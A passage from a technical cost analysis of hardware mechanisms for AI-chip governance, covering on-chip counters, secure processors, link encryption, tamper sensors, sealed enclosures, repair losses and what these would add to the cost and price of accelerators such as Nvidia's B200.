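| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 0.1–0.3 mm² | 0.01–0.03% |

Memory encryption is the easiest of these to omit. The memory sits in the same package as the accelerator, so an enclosure around the package would protect the traffic between them. An enclosure around a whole rack would also protect the NVLink traffic inside it.

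Some of the encryption hardware already exists. The H100 can encrypt PCIe traffic, though this adds delay, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network controller can encrypt up to 100 gigabytes a second. Where a chip already encrypts a link at full speed, governance requires adding only control over the keys. The guarantee processor would give a key only to approved accelerators, which would limit the size of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random sample of the traffic if the hardware can't keep up with all of it.

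### Counters and what makes them trustworthy

The H100 already measures most of what a regulator might want to know. According to Ansari's account of a 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, it has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Kulp and colleagues suggested adding logic to cap these counts according to a licence.

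Counters would take little area. An 80-bit counter needs roughly 1,000 gates, so six counters for each active compute unit would occupy about 0.03 mm² in total. A 64-bit counter that recorded every operation at an H100's full speed would run out after 2.6 hours, and lasting five years would take 79 bits. Counting whole matrix instructions, each of which performs many operations, would need fewer bits.

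To make the count trustworthy, O'Gara and colleagues would allow a reset only under agreed conditions, such as the arrival of a new licence. A total that must last the chip's lifetime also needs storage that survives power loss. OpenTitan's next stand-alone design, Earl Grey 2, replaces flash and fuses with resistive memory to suit newer processes. An accelerator could instead keep an encrypted record on an external chip, but the owner might restore an old copy with a lower count. To detect this, the accelerator needs at least a small counter of its own that can't go backwards.

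Fuses can keep a count that can't be reversed, because the chip burns one for each step and can't restore it. O'Gara and colleagues consider this practical only for rare events, such as licence activations. It could also work for computation if each fuse stood for one hour at full speed, about 7×10¹⁸ operations. Five years would take 43,800 fuses, or 0.18 mm² if fuses don't get smaller in manufacturing processes below 16 nanometres. The chip should burn each fuse and confirm the change before it releases the next hour's allowance. Otherwise, an owner could avoid having the work counted by cutting the power just before each hour ended. However, an honest user would lose the rest of the hour's allowance when a machine restarts.

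A licence that expires on a set date also needs a clock. Without one, an owner could save up licences and use them all at once. OpenTitan's always-on timer takes only 7,600 gates, but a timer alone can't measure how long the chip has been off. The clock also needs a battery, or a trusted server that supplies the time at each start. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers may slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. The sensors and battery that protect against this add more to the parts list than to the die area.

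The chip has to sign each count it sends to an inspector with a key that the owner can't extract. In Riedel and colleagues' breakdown of OpenTitan, the circuits for public-key arithmetic, key management and random numbers total about 700,000 gates. That is roughly 700 times the size of one counter, but it takes up only 0.03 mm² on an H100, and one set of these circuits can sign the reports for every counter on the chip. The designer also has to protect the path from the counters to the secure processor, because a count altered on the way would still get a valid signature.

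### Comparing the options

| Circuit | Area | Share of the accelerator | Main condition or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan without flash | 0.23–0.32 mm² | 0.03–0.04% of an H100 | Firmware stored elsewhere |
| OpenTitan with 1 MB of ordinary memory instead | 0.64–0.73 mm² | 0.08–0.09% of an H100 | Firmware reloaded at each start |
| Caliptra 2.1 | 0.5–0.8 mm² | 0.06–0.1% of an H100 | Cryptography's share of the logic |
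| Counters in every active compute unit | 0.03 mm² | 0.004% of an H100 | A secure processor to read and sign them |
| Fuses for five years of hourly counts | 0.18 mm² | 0.02% of an H100 | No shrinkage below 16 nanometres |
| NVLink encryption | 0.8–1.9 mm² | 0.1–0.2% of an H100 | Level of side-channel protection |
| Guarantee processor | 5–10 mm² | 0.3–0.6% of a B200 | As fast as one compute unit |

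A chip could check licences and keep a permanent count using about 0.5 mm², or 0.06% of an H100, for the counters, the fuses and OpenTitan without flash. A full guarantee system on a B200, with a secure processor the size of Caliptra and encryption for NVLink, which is twice as fast as on an H100, would take 7 to 15 mm², or 0.4–0.9% of the chip. That is at least as much area as 10,000 elliptic-curve security blocks would take on a B200.

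Nvidia leaves 12 of the B200's compute units switched off to allow for defects. At 5 mm² each, they take up 60 mm², at least four times the area of the full guarantee system.

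## What would tamper sensors and sealed enclosures cost?

Tamper sensors would add little to the die areas in the previous section, about 0.002 mm² to protect one secure processor and perhaps 1.5 mm² to cover a whole H100. The cost of a secure enclosure lies instead in materials, assembly, cooling and lost repairs. There is no public estimate of what an enclosure for a data-center accelerator would cost.

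### Sensors on the die

A sudden change in voltage or temperature alters the speed of a chip's gates, which can cause errors in a security check. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a sensor that detects this with a delay line, a chain of gates whose delay the sensor tunes to match a normal clock pulse. If someone disturbs the clock, voltage or temperature, the delay and the pulse no longer match, and the sensor raises an alarm within the same clock cycle. The sensor retunes itself slowly, so gradual warming doesn't set it off.

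He et al. tested 50 sensors on a 65-nanometre process, where each takes up 1,500 µm². Their software also generates the layout for other processes, which saves design work. The 28-nanometre version takes up 459 µm². Both areas are graded "derived", though only the 1,500 µm² figure comes from a finished chip.

The number of sensors an accelerator needs depends on how far away each one can detect a disturbance. Nabhan, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues (2026), in *HEED*, fired 13,431 electromagnetic pulses at an FPGA that contained an encryption circuit and a similar sensor. The sensor's detection area extended over hundreds of micrometres. It raised an alarm for 10,326 pulses, including all 144 that caused an encryption error. With only 144 errors, the true miss rate for error-causing pulses could still be as high as 2%.

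The figures in the table are for one sensor every 500 µm, except where another spacing is given. The areas are probably too high, because they don't allow for the 28-nanometre sensor shrinking on an H100's process.

| What the sensors cover | Sensors | Area | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure processor the size of Caliptra | 4 | 0.002 mm² | 0.0002% |
| The whole die, one per square millimetre | 814 | 0.4 mm² | 0.05% |
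| The whole die, one every 500 µm | about 3,260 | 1.5 mm² | 0.2% |
| 10,000 security blocks, one sensor each | 10,000 | 4.6 mm² | 0.6% |

The area in the last row is more than the 4.1 mm² that Petrie estimated for the security blocks themselves. Neighbouring blocks could share sensors, but the off-switch design would still need far more sensors than a single secure processor would.

A different sensor design could change these figures more than a newer process would. *An FLL-Based Clock Glitch Detector for Security Circuits* (2022) describes a detector on a 5-nanometre process that samples the clock 64 to 144 times per cycle. According to He and colleagues, its area is 192 million squares, each 5 nanometres wide, which works out at 4,800 µm². That is ten times the area of their own sensor on a 28-nanometre process. The detector handles clocks only up to 40 megahertz, so it suits a slow security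 circuit better than an accelerator's main logic.

Sensors that detect laser light need much denser coverage. He et al. cite three designs that add 3%, 20% and 28% to the area of the circuit they protect. Caliptra occupies up to 0.8 mm², so protecting it would add at most 0.22 mm². Covering an entire H100 at the same rates would take 24 to 228 mm², so a designer would have good reason to protect only the governance block. A fine wire mesh above the circuits takes up no transistor area, but it uses wiring layers that the chip's power and signal connections also need. There is no public figure for how much wiring space a mesh would take on an accelerator.

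False alarms may cost more than the sensors' silicon. Nabhan and colleagues recorded 17 false alarms in 1,650 tests with deliberate electrical noise and temperature changes. Those tests were harsher than normal use, so the 1% rate doesn't apply in a data center. If each sensor gave one false alarm every thousand years (an invented figure), an H100 with 3,260 sensors would have about three a year, and a cluster of 100,000 such chips would have almost 900 a day. A designer could respond to most alarms by repeating the security check, and reserve permanent shutdown for stronger evidence of tampering.

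Chipmakers can already buy tamper sensors or build their own. Design & Reuse's *Agile Analog announces deal with tier 1 US customer* (2025) reports the sale of voltage, clock, temperature and electromagnetic sensors for a communications chip on TSMC's N4P process, which is in the same family as the H100's process. Flaherty's *Clock attack monitor boosts analog IP security* reports an earlier delivery to a major data-center chip designer in Taiwan. Secure-IC's *Digital Sensor* is a single block that detects several kinds of disturbance and needs no calibration after design.

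Intel first shipped a sensor of this type in its 12th-generation Core processors, to protect the small processor that manages security. Analogue sensors are more precise, but Intel chose a digital circuit over separate analogue sensors partly because it was small, already proven at the company and easy to move to new manufacturing processes, according to Intel's slides from the 2022 Black Hat security conference.

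Neither Agile Analog's announcement nor Secure-IC's product sheet gives a price or die area, and IP vendors usually negotiate licence fees privately. A hypothetical fee of $500,000 would add $5 per accelerator if spread over 100,000 accelerators, or 10 cents if spread over 5 million.

### How the two kinds of enclosure work

A tamper-evident enclosure can be passive, with no electricity or connection to the accelerator's circuits, but its cost includes visits by an inspector. Petrie and Aarne suggest adopting seals used to monitor nuclear materials. Data centers usually already have cameras.

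A tamper-responsive enclosure can monitor the resistance or capacitance of a mesh in its walls, or how radio waves reflect inside it. It needs a battery to keep monitoring when the mains power is off.

The battery limits what can stay on without mains power. A common coin cell holds about 0.66 watt-hours, enough to run one of He and colleagues' 65-nanometre sensors for eight weeks. At the same power per sensor, 3,260 of them would draw 1.6 watts and drain the cell in 25 minutes. A simple mesh monitor, assumed to draw 20 microwatts, could run for almost four years. The battery should therefore power the mesh and the response circuit, and most of the on-die sensors should run only on mains power.

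The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. Erasing the keys and data is enough to keep a model's weights secret if someone also finds out about the intrusion. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" message, so that a missing message prompts an investigation. If the accelerator can run without the keys, erasing them isn't enough to enforce limits on its use, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can remove the circuit that enforces those limits.

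Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip. Large capacitors could store enough charge to burn out essential circuits, and a manufacturer could add them without changing the main die. Thousands or millions of antifuses spread through the die could make it permanently unusable, but only the chip's designer could include them. The most experimental option is to put nanothermite on the chip's surface and ignite it with a small electrical pulse. Petrie and Aarne don't give a price for any of the three. Capacitors are probably the cheapest to build because they are ordinary parts. Every method needs testing to show that it works reliably and doesn't go off by accident.

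An enclosure can also work without the battery if a secret key is derived from its exact electrical properties, which vary slightly from one unit to the next. This is called a physically unclonable function. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key. Recovering the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so some designs would need both. Destroying the key disables the accelerator only if the key protects something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware.

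### What existing products show about price

The closest products are hardware security modules, which hold cryptographic keys for banks and other organisations. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that only four devices had the highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about how its enclosures work, so outsiders can't estimate the cost from a parts list.

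Hardware security modules sell for roughly thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, and countertop payment terminals for a few hundred. These are general market levels rather than quotations, so they are graded "guessed". A module's price also includes certification, software and support, whose costs are spread over few units. The best evidence of what a stronger enclosure adds would be the price difference between two otherwise identical modules, one at level 4 and the other with weaker protection. No such pair seems to be on the market, and no public breakdown gives the enclosure's share of the price.

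The price of a payment terminal is a more useful upper limit on the cost of tamper protection. Many terminals contain a protective mesh, switches that detect opening and a battery that keeps the keys in memory until someone tampers with the device. The price also covers the screen, card readers, processor, casing and profit. If a terminal sells for $300, its maker spends half of that on parts and assembly, and a tenth of that half goes on tamper protection, the protection costs $15. Both fractions are assumptions, but doubling both would raise the cost to only $60.

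Most protective mesh is essentially a flexible circuit board with very fine tracks. Suppliers generally quote for each design instead of publishing prices. In large volumes, enough mesh for one accelerator would probably cost between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars, but this too is a guess. The mesh is unlikely to be the main expense, because an accelerator's enclosure has to let through far more heat and data than a payment terminal's.

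### Heat and connections

A card that takes all its power from a standard PCIe slot can draw at most 75 watts, and a payment terminal uses much less. A B200's 1,200 watts is 16 times the card's limit. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the enclosure wall either between the chip and its cooler or outside both.

A wall between the chip and the cooler has to conduct heat very well. If all 1,200 watts pass through the B200's 1,600 mm² of silicon, each square millimetre carries 0.75 watts. An ordinary plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a thermal conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, would make the chip run 250°C hotter. A filled plastic that conducts ten times as well would add 25°C, which is still a lot for a chip near its temperature limit. The wall would probably need to be mostly metal, or thinner than 0.1 mm, and it would still have to detect tampering.

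If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to cross the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any direct line of sight, with radio measurements to detect changes in its shape. The foam would resist the airflow, so the fans would use more power. For liquid cooling, one B200 needs about 1.7 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10°C, and a rack of 72 needs about 124 litres a minute. The pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to the building's coolant through a heat exchanger. The closed loop adds the heat exchanger and a pump, and the pump would be hard to repair because it is sealed inside.

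The data connections an enclosure needs depend on its size. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, all of its NVLink traffic crosses the wall, at up to 1,800 gigabytes a second for a B200. That is 14 times the 128 gigabytes a second that an H100 exchanges over PCIe. An enclosure around the whole rack keeps this traffic inside, so only the power, coolant and connections to the wider network cross. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures, especially ones that fit a standard tray or rack, to be faster to design because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular accelerator.

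*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists affordable, scalable tamper protection for advanced accelerators as an unsolved problem, with cooling and fast connections as the main examples of the difficulty. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2 to 10 person-years covers only labour. For the enclosure itself, they set only the goal that the hardware shouldn't significantly increase the total cost of a data center.

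### The cost of repairs

Meta's training of Llama 3 gives some idea of how often large clusters need attention. According to Petrie and Aarne, the run used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If all 466 were unexpected, hardware caused about 363, or about 15 a year for every 100 accelerators.

This rate counts interruptions to training, not broken accelerators. It can include faults in cables, network equipment and host computers, and restarting the machine may clear some of these faults. The example below assumes that each accelerator costs $30,000 and that a quarter of the hardware interruptions involve a failed accelerator, which gives a failure rate of about 4% a year.

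Suppose nobody may open a sealed enclosure, and the owner has to retire everything inside after the first failure. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, that failure would retire four accelerators if each tray were sealed separately, or all 72 if the rack were sealed as one unit.

| Sealed unit | Chance of a failure within a year | Hardware retired in the first year, per accelerator in use |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 4% | $1,200 |
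| Tray of four | 15% | $4,500 |
| Rack of 72 | 95% | $28,400 |

Sealing accounts for only part of the $1,200, since the owner of an unsealed accelerator would also have to repair or replace it if it failed. Most of the difference between the rows is the cost of discarding accelerators that still work. For a tray, this cost is about $3,300 per accelerator in the first year. If every hardware interruption meant a failed accelerator, the chance of a failure within a year would be 15% for one accelerator, 48% for a tray and almost 100% for a rack.

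A sensible owner would leave a failed accelerator inside the rack and keep using the others rather than scrap the whole rack. At a 4% annual failure rate, an average of 61 of the 72 accelerators would still work after four years, and the rack would lose about 8% of its computing power over that period. To have a 95% chance of 72 working accelerators at the end, the owner would need to start with about 91. At the 15% rate, only about 38 of the original 72 would survive for four years, which would make sealing a rack very expensive.

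The lower failure rate looks manageable, because an unsealed rack would need 11 or 12 replacement accelerators over the same four years. The bigger risk is a single fault that stops the whole rack. Petrie and Aarne think failures would be easier to work around in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. A designer could also keep power supplies and pumps outside the enclosure, where technicians can reach them.

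Supervised repairs could avoid most of these losses. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of how many a frontier developer uses. At a 4% annual failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have 4,000 failures a year, or about 11 a day. If an inspector watched each repair and fitted a new seal for $500 (an invented price), this would cost $2 million a year, or $20 per accelerator. Supervised repair suits a tamper-evident enclosure, provided both sides trust the inspector and the technicians work only on the failed part.

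A tamper-responsive enclosure is harder to service, because an authorised technician needs a way to switch off the response before opening it. That procedure must also be secure, which adds to the design and testing. Accidental responses would add to the failures. If one enclosure in a thousand disabled its contents by mistake each year (again an invented rate), a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose an average of 100 a year, worth $3 million. The average is the same for any size of enclosure, but with sealed racks each accidental response would disable 72 accelerators at once.

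## What would the blocks add to the cost of one accelerator, against its price and margin?

A hardened secure processor with counters would add about $2 to $29 to the cost of an Nvidia B200, with the engineering cost spread over five million chips. Ten thousand security blocks would add $7 to $36. A guarantee processor in a secure enclosure would add $61 to $1,051, most of it for the enclosure. The silicon costs in these totals are graded "derived", but the engineering and enclosure costs are guesses. The totals leave out lost computing performance, which for the security blocks could be worth roughly ten times as much as all the other costs combined.

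The calculation has three terms:

added unit cost = one-time engineering cost ÷ chips sold + area share × cost of a good die + added parts and assembly

The area share is the block's area divided by the die's area. A good die is one that passes its tests, and its cost includes a share of the cost of the failed dies from the same wafer. For an accelerator with two dies, such as the B200, the calculation uses the area and cost of both.

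Lost performance belongs on a separate line, because it reduces what the maker earns instead of adding to what it spends:

lost revenue = share of performance lost × selling price

The same square millimetre shouldn't count in full as both added silicon cost and lost performance. If the die grows to make room for a block, the maker pays for more silicon but loses no performance. If the die stays the same size, it costs the same as before, but the maker loses whatever the block displaced.

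### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* is the most detailed public estimate of the production cost of a recent accelerator. It covers the finished module but excludes research spending, software and the server around it. The uncertainty range is $5,700 to $7,300.

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
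| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Two logic dies | about $920 | 14% |
| Packaging losses, circuit board, power parts and testing | about $1,480 | 23% |

The last two rows are calculations from Epoch AI's inputs. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that 40–70% of its dies are good, most likely 60%. About 62 dies of 800 mm² fit on a wafer, so at 60% yield 37 are good and each costs $460. Two cost $920, which agrees with Epoch AI's statement that logic makes up less than 15% of the total. The pair would cost $790 at 70% yield and $1,380 at 40%.

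The maker also loses some dies in packaging, because it has to scrap the dies and memory in any finished package that fails its test. Epoch AI assumes that 65–95% of packages pass. If 80% pass, the silicon in each B200 that reaches a customer costs about $1,150, or 72 cents per square millimetre. The worked cases below use that figure.

That estimate is slightly too low if the blocks make the die larger. A die that is 1% larger costs about 1.7% more, because fewer dies fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. An extra square millimetre therefore costs about $1.20, so even a 10 mm² guarantee processor would need only about $12 of silicon.

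An older estimate gives a similar total. According to Tom's Hardware, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James put the production cost of a B200 at around $6,000 and that of an H100 at $3,100. Both estimates use memory prices that have since risen, so a B200 made today probably costs more, but the silicon costs in the worked cases would hardly change.

### Prices, volumes and margins

Nvidia doesn't publish its prices. Epoch AI estimates that the company receives $33,000 to $42,000 for each B200 sold as part of a GB200, which pairs two B200s with a general-purpose processor, and $38,000 to $49,000 per accelerator for the newer GB300. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a standalone B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The worked cases use an assumed price of $35,000, which leaves a gross profit of $28,600 after production costs.

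Prices rose again with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per Rubin accelerator for the largest cloud companies. The estimate is labelled a bill of materials, but PC Gamer points out that $55,000 is the price buyers pay.

Rubin's production cost is much less certain. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives $38,902 for a board with two Rubin accelerators and one general-purpose processor, but doesn't name a source. The stated memory total covers the processor's memory and only one accelerator's. Without the processor's memory, the board costs about $9,800 per accelerator, or $12,200 if the second accelerator's memory really is missing from the total. Both figures include half the cost of the processor itself.

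| Accelerator | Production cost | Price to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about $3,100 | $22,000–30,000 in 2025 |
| Nvidia B200 | $5,700–7,300 | $33,000–42,000 in a GB200 |
| Nvidia Rubin | $10,000–12,000, weak evidence | about $55,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | Amazon keeps the chips and rents them out |

The leading products ship in large volumes. Huang said Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell accelerators by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI, working backwards from revenue, estimated about 15% fewer. For its production-cost estimate, it assumed total Blackwell shipments of 4.5 to 5 million.

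Nvidia sold an estimated 1.6 to 2 million accelerators in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. This assumes that 80–85% of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue came from computing hardware, as in recent years, and that the average accelerator brought in $45,000 to $55,000. At that rate, five million accelerators is less than a year's output, and a reasonable volume for one successful design.

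Other makers sell fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that 310,000 of Google's TPU v7 chips shipped in the first quarter of 2026, with a range of 232,000 to 399,000. AMD sold about $7.2 billion of Instinct accelerators in 2025, which would be 360,000 chips at an assumed price of $20,000 each.

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the October 2026 quarter, on revenue of $115.8 billion. The company expects 71–72% the following quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for the B200 alone is higher, at about 80%, partly because Nvidia sells most accelerators inside larger systems, on which its margin is probably lower.

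Research and development is an operating expense, so it doesn't affect gross margin. Nvidia spent $4.7 billion on it in the quarter that ended in October 2025, about 81% of its operating expenses. Total operating expenses had grown to $9.2 billion by the October 2026 quarter. If the research share stayed the same, Nvidia now spends about $7.4 billion a quarter on research and development, or $80 million a day.

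### Three worked cases

The areas in the table come from the earlier estimates for each circuit. Each case has a low and a high value, and in practice the high values wouldn't all occur together.

| Input | Secure processor with counters | 10,000 security blocks | Guarantee processor in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area on a B200 | 0.5–1.2 mm² | 6–16 mm² | 7–15 mm² |
| Share of the B200's dies | 0.03–0.08% | 0.4–1.0% | 0.4–0.9% |
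| One-time engineering cost | $5–90 million | $10–100 million | $30–200 million |
| Added parts and assembly | $1–10 | $1–5 | $50–1,000 |

Adapting a finished design for the secure processor would cost $5 million, and developing a new one on the scale of OpenTitan would cost $90 million. The block would also need an external memory chip for firmware, perhaps a small battery for the clock, and time to load keys and test it. The high estimate of die area includes room for sensors that detect laser attacks.

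No source estimates the labour for security blocks, so $10–100 million is a guess. The high figure allows for verifying the whole chip and for an extra round of manufacturing. The low area estimate is for elliptic-curve blocks at the B200's average transistor density, and the high estimate allows for the wiring and loose packing that a transistor count omits.

The $30 million for the guarantee processor is IFP's budget for a prototype. The high figure is double the top of Petrie and Aarne's budget, to cover the accelerator designer's own work. The enclosure's cost is the least well supported estimate. The low figure of $50 is near the top of the range from the comparison with payment terminals, while $1,000 is a guess that allows for a metal housing, coolant connections, a battery and a way to disable the chip. Enclosures for a rack of 72 accelerators would cost $3,600 at the low figure and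 $72,000 at the high one.

| Added unit cost | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips | 5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor with counters | $51–911 | $6–101 | $2–29 |
| 10,000 security blocks | $105–1,016 | $15–116 | $7–36 |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | $355–3,011 | $85–1,211 | $61–1,051 |

Engineering makes up almost the entire cost of the secure processor at 100,000 chips. At five million chips, engineering is still the largest item in the high estimate, at $18 out of $29, while the silicon costs less than a dollar. A better estimate of OpenTitan's labour would therefore improve this total far more than a better estimate of its die area.

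The enclosure is different because every accelerator, or every rack, needs its own, so raising production from one million to five million chips cuts the high total by only 13%. Makers might get a volume discount on materials, but there is no published price to apply it to.

The next table compares the five-million-chip totals with the B200's production cost of $6,400, price of $35,000 and gross profit of $28,600.

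| Added cost at 5 million chips | Share of unit cost | Share of price | Share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor with counters | 0.04–0.45% | 0.01–0.08% | 0.01–0.10% |
| 10,000 security blocks | 0.11–0.57% | 0.02–0.10% | 0.03–0.13% |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | 1.0–16% | 0.2–3.0% | 0.2–3.7% |

The most expensive enclosure adds 16% to Nvidia's cost for a B200 but only 3% to the price a customer pays, if Nvidia passes on the cost without a markup. The first percentage is more than five times the second, so someone could make the hardware sound expensive or cheap by choosing which one to quote.

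### When the die can't grow

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits one rectangle at a time, and the standard rectangle is at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm². The H100's die is 814 mm² and each of the B200's dies is about 800 mm². The remaining 40 to 60 mm² isn't all usable, because the die has to fit within both dimensions and leave room for the saw cuts between dies. Designers of the largest accelerators generally treat the die as full, so a new block takes space from something else.

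If the security blocks take space from the computing circuits, their cost should be measured against the chip's selling price rather than the cost of its silicon. Half a percent of a B200's silicon costs about $6, whereas half a percent of its selling price is $175. Petrie's estimate that 10,000 security blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100 could be converted into either kind of cost.

An intermediate measure is the cost of replacing the lost computing power by producing 0.5% more accelerators, each with its own memory and packaging. That would be 0.5% of $6,400, or $32 for every B200 sold.

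| Value of the displaced area on a B200 | At the cost of silicon | At the cost of replacement accelerators | At the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor with counters | $0.40–0.90 | $2–5 | $11–26 |
| 10,000 security blocks | $4–11 | $24–64 | $130–350 |
| Guarantee processor and link encryption | $5–11 | $28–60 | $150–330 |

The cost of silicon is the right measure when the die has room to grow, as it does in many smaller accelerators. The foundry could probably supply the extra wafers, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity for AI accelerators in 2025. The four companies spent $7 billion on logic that year, out of $52.1 billion for all components, so 0.5% more logic would have cost them $35 million in total.

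The cost of replacement accelerators is the relevant measure when the die is full but the maker can get enough memory and packaging to build more accelerators. It leaves out the power and space the buyer has to find for the extra machines.

The selling price applies when the maker can't build any more accelerators. Memory supply was close to setting that limit at the end of 2025, when accelerators from the same four designers took 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In such a shortage, a 0.5% slowdown in each accelerator leaves the maker with less computing power to sell, and it can't make up the difference by building more.

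The figures in the last column value lost performance at the selling price, which assumes that price rises in proportion to performance. They are upper limits because a governance block would take away computing circuits but not memory. Buyers pay for memory too, and many AI tasks run only as fast as the memory can deliver data. IFP describes Nvidia's B30A as offering half the performance of a B300 at half the price, which supports the assumption, but a B30A is roughly half of a B300 in every respect, including memory.

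A designer can often avoid the loss. A 1 mm² secure processor might fit into an otherwise unused gap between larger circuits. To make room for a guarantee processor, the designer could give up one of the B200's spare compute units. Customers would get the same performance, but slightly fewer dies would have enough working units to be sold.

The blocks could also go on a separate small die. About 6,600 dies of 10 mm² fit on a wafer, so each would cost less than $3 even on the B200's manufacturing process. The extra space in the package would cost about the same, using Epoch AI's price of $17,000 for a packaging wafer. The effect on packaging yield matters more, because each failed package wastes about $3,800 of dies and memory. If the small die lowered the yield from 80% to 79.9%, the added scrap would cost $6 per accelerator, about as much as the die and its space together. The small die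 would also need its own masks, and the main die would need a connection to it.

This doesn't work for most security blocks, because they have to sit beside the circuits they control. Petrie suggests putting some of them in the logic layer at the bottom of a memory stack, where they would be hard for an attacker to reach and would take up none of the main die. The rest would still have to be spread across the accelerator's own circuits.

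Performance can also fall without any loss of area. If the security blocks made the chip run 1% slower, the loss would be worth up to $350 per B200, nearly ten times the high estimate for the blocks. Saving area at the expense of speed is therefore usually a bad trade. For example, using an H100's computing circuits to encrypt its fast links would avoid the need for dedicated circuits. But even at Petrie and Aarne's figure of 3%, the lost performance would be worth $750 at an average price of $25,000, far more than the silicon for dedicated circuits would cost.

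The gap between the measures is wider for more expensive products. On a Rubin accelerator, 0.5% of the price is $275. Rubin's newer manufacturing process raises the cost of silicon much less than the price. Epoch AI puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000, 18% more than the figure it used for the B200.

### How the totals compare with a tolerable burden

Petrie and Aarne guess that the burden on companies that develop AI models becomes significant at 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% under regulation and 20% with high-level support. Because these companies are the buyers, the fairest comparison is with the price they pay. On a $35,000 accelerator, the thresholds are $350–700, $1,750 and $7,000, the last of which is more than a B200 costs to make.

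At a volume of five million chips, the secure processor's cost per chip is far below every threshold, even if the area it displaces is valued at the chip's selling price. The security blocks also have a small direct cost, but the performance lost to them could bring the total to $375 per chip, or just over 1% of the selling price. If all 10,000 blocks used post-quantum signatures, they could occupy up to 2.9% of a B200 and displace about $1,000 of performance. That cost would be too high under typical conditions but still acceptable under regulation.

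The enclosed guarantee processor could fall above or below the typical threshold. Its low total is 0.2% of the price, or 0.6% with lost performance. Its high total is 3.9% with lost performance, which is above that threshold but below the one for regulation. If Nvidia also applied its usual markup to the enclosure, the increase would be over 12%, which would be tolerable only with high-level support.

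The blocks would take up a larger share of the price of chips made in small numbers. At 100,000 chips, the high estimates for the secure processor and the security blocks rise to 2.6% and 2.9% of a B200's price, not counting any lost performance. A rule that adds little to the cost of Nvidia's main product could therefore be a real burden on a specialised accelerator with few buyers. Makers could reduce that burden by sharing one open design, as the founders of Caliptra did, because this would spread much of the engineering cost over all their chips.

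The thresholds are more precise than the available price estimates. HSBC estimated that a rack of 72 GB200 accelerators sells for $2.6 million, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2–3.5 million. An outsider could hardly detect a 1–2% price increase when estimates differ this much. The thresholds also cover only cost, and a buyer might object more to false alarms or difficult repairs than to an extra $700.

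### Who would pay

Nvidia could easily afford the engineering cost. A cost of $100 million would be little more than a day of its estimated research spending, and about 1% of the more than $10 billion that Huang said the company had spent on its modern GPU architectures and designs. Nvidia's operating expenses for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 were about $25 billion.

A delay would cost much more than the engineering. Suppose a problem with a governance block held up Rubin for a month, and Nvidia sold 600,000 GB300 accelerators at $43,500 each instead of the same number of Rubins at $55,000. It would lose $6.9 billion in revenue, 69 times the high engineering estimate for the security blocks. This example is only illustrative, and the older chips' lower manufacturing cost would offset part of the loss. But the risk of delay helps explain why a company as profitable as Nvidia might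 resist a small addition to its design.

Nvidia could also pay for the silicon and small parts without much effect on its profits. At two million accelerators a quarter, $36 each comes to $72 million, or less than 0.1% of its latest quarterly gross profit. By comparison, the fall in gross margin that Nvidia expects next quarter is worth $3.6 billion to $4.9 billion.

Buyers might pay instead, depending on how Nvidia sets its prices. If it aims to keep a gross margin of 75%, each extra dollar of production cost raises the price by $4. Epoch AI applies this reasoning to the H200, which costs about $1,000 more to make than an H100 because of its larger memory, and so might sell for $4,000 more. On that basis, a $1,000 enclosure would add $4,000 to the price. The engineering cost wouldn't get the same markup, because it isn't included in the production cost used to calculate gross margin.

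When accelerators are scarce, the price depends mainly on what buyers are willing to pay. A governance block gives most of them nothing they want, so Nvidia might be unable to charge more for it, and the cost would then reduce its margin. Nvidia could pass on the cost more easily if a rule covered every maker, since buyers couldn't avoid it by choosing another supplier.

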